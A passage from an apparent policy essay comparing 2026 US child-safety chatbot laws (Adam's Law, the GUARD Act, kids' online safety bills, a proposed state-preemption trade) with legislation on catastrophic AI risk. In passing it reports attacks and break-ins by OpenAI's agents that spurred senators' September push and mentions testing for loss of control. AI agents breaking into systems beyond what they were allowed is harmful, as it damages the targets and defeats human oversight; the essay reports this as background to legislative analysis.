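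Of the 2026 laws, Adam's Law makes audits compulsory, while SB 813 sets up a voluntary system, as described in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Legislators may find it easier to impose duties on companies when the duties protect children. They may also have made SB 813 voluntary because nobody has settled how to assess a very capable model. The difference doesn't show that the children's bills weakened SB 813, and California had already imposed compulsory duties on the largest developers through SB 53.

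California's laws also illustrate Brundage's patchwork. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers and trains very large models must now satisfy child-safety auditors under one law and publish a catastrophic-risk framework under another. The child-safety auditors check things like whether the chatbot alerts parents, and have no reason to check whether it can help make a pathogen.

### Congress has the same sponsors and the same deadlock

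The main federal bill on children and chatbots is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to let chatbots urge minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026).

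Three of the five senators named as sponsors of the child-protection bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*) have also sponsored bills on broader AI risks. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. They pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (letter obtained by Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mark Warner sponsored a separate AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

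This overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators who take up children's safety lose interest in catastrophic risk. It doesn't prove Weiss's claim that concern for children opened the way for other safety bills. Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner may simply want to regulate AI, and the agents' break-ins and public warnings by AI companies' own staff were a more immediate cause of their September push.

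The broader bills stalled for reasons that had little to do with children. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump had called the danger a "hoax", that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and that neither party had agreed on a plan. Some Democrats and safety advocates also disliked the most comprehensive House bill because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

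Children's safety bills have struggled in Congress as well, so any time they took from catastrophic risk has produced little. In June the House passed a package by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A duty of care would make platforms take reasonable steps to prevent harm from their designs. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

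### The proposed exchange

The clearest threat of displacement was a package that the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, were negotiating in June 2026. It would block state AI laws for three years, and in return the White House would support the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and a bill against deepfakes, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. If the package had covered the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois, Congress would have suspended those laws as part of a deal to protect children.

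Leicht feared that children's bills would satisfy the demand for regulation, whereas in this case their popularity would have helped win votes for less regulation of other risks. The proposal would also have been a poor solution to the patchwork Brundage described, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal rules on catastrophic risk.

It was never settled how much state law the deal would override. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Blackburn's office said the deal would not include "blanket preemption" of AI laws, and that she had played the main part in blocking an earlier attempt to suspend them. Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) that children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that White House officials disagreed about how far to go. By resisting the deal, the children's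 groups were in effect also helping to defend the state laws on catastrophic risk.

Child safety and catastrophic risk may compete more directly in the Congress that begins in January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, which could consider both kinds of risk together. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, AI bills will compete for time with those committees' other business.
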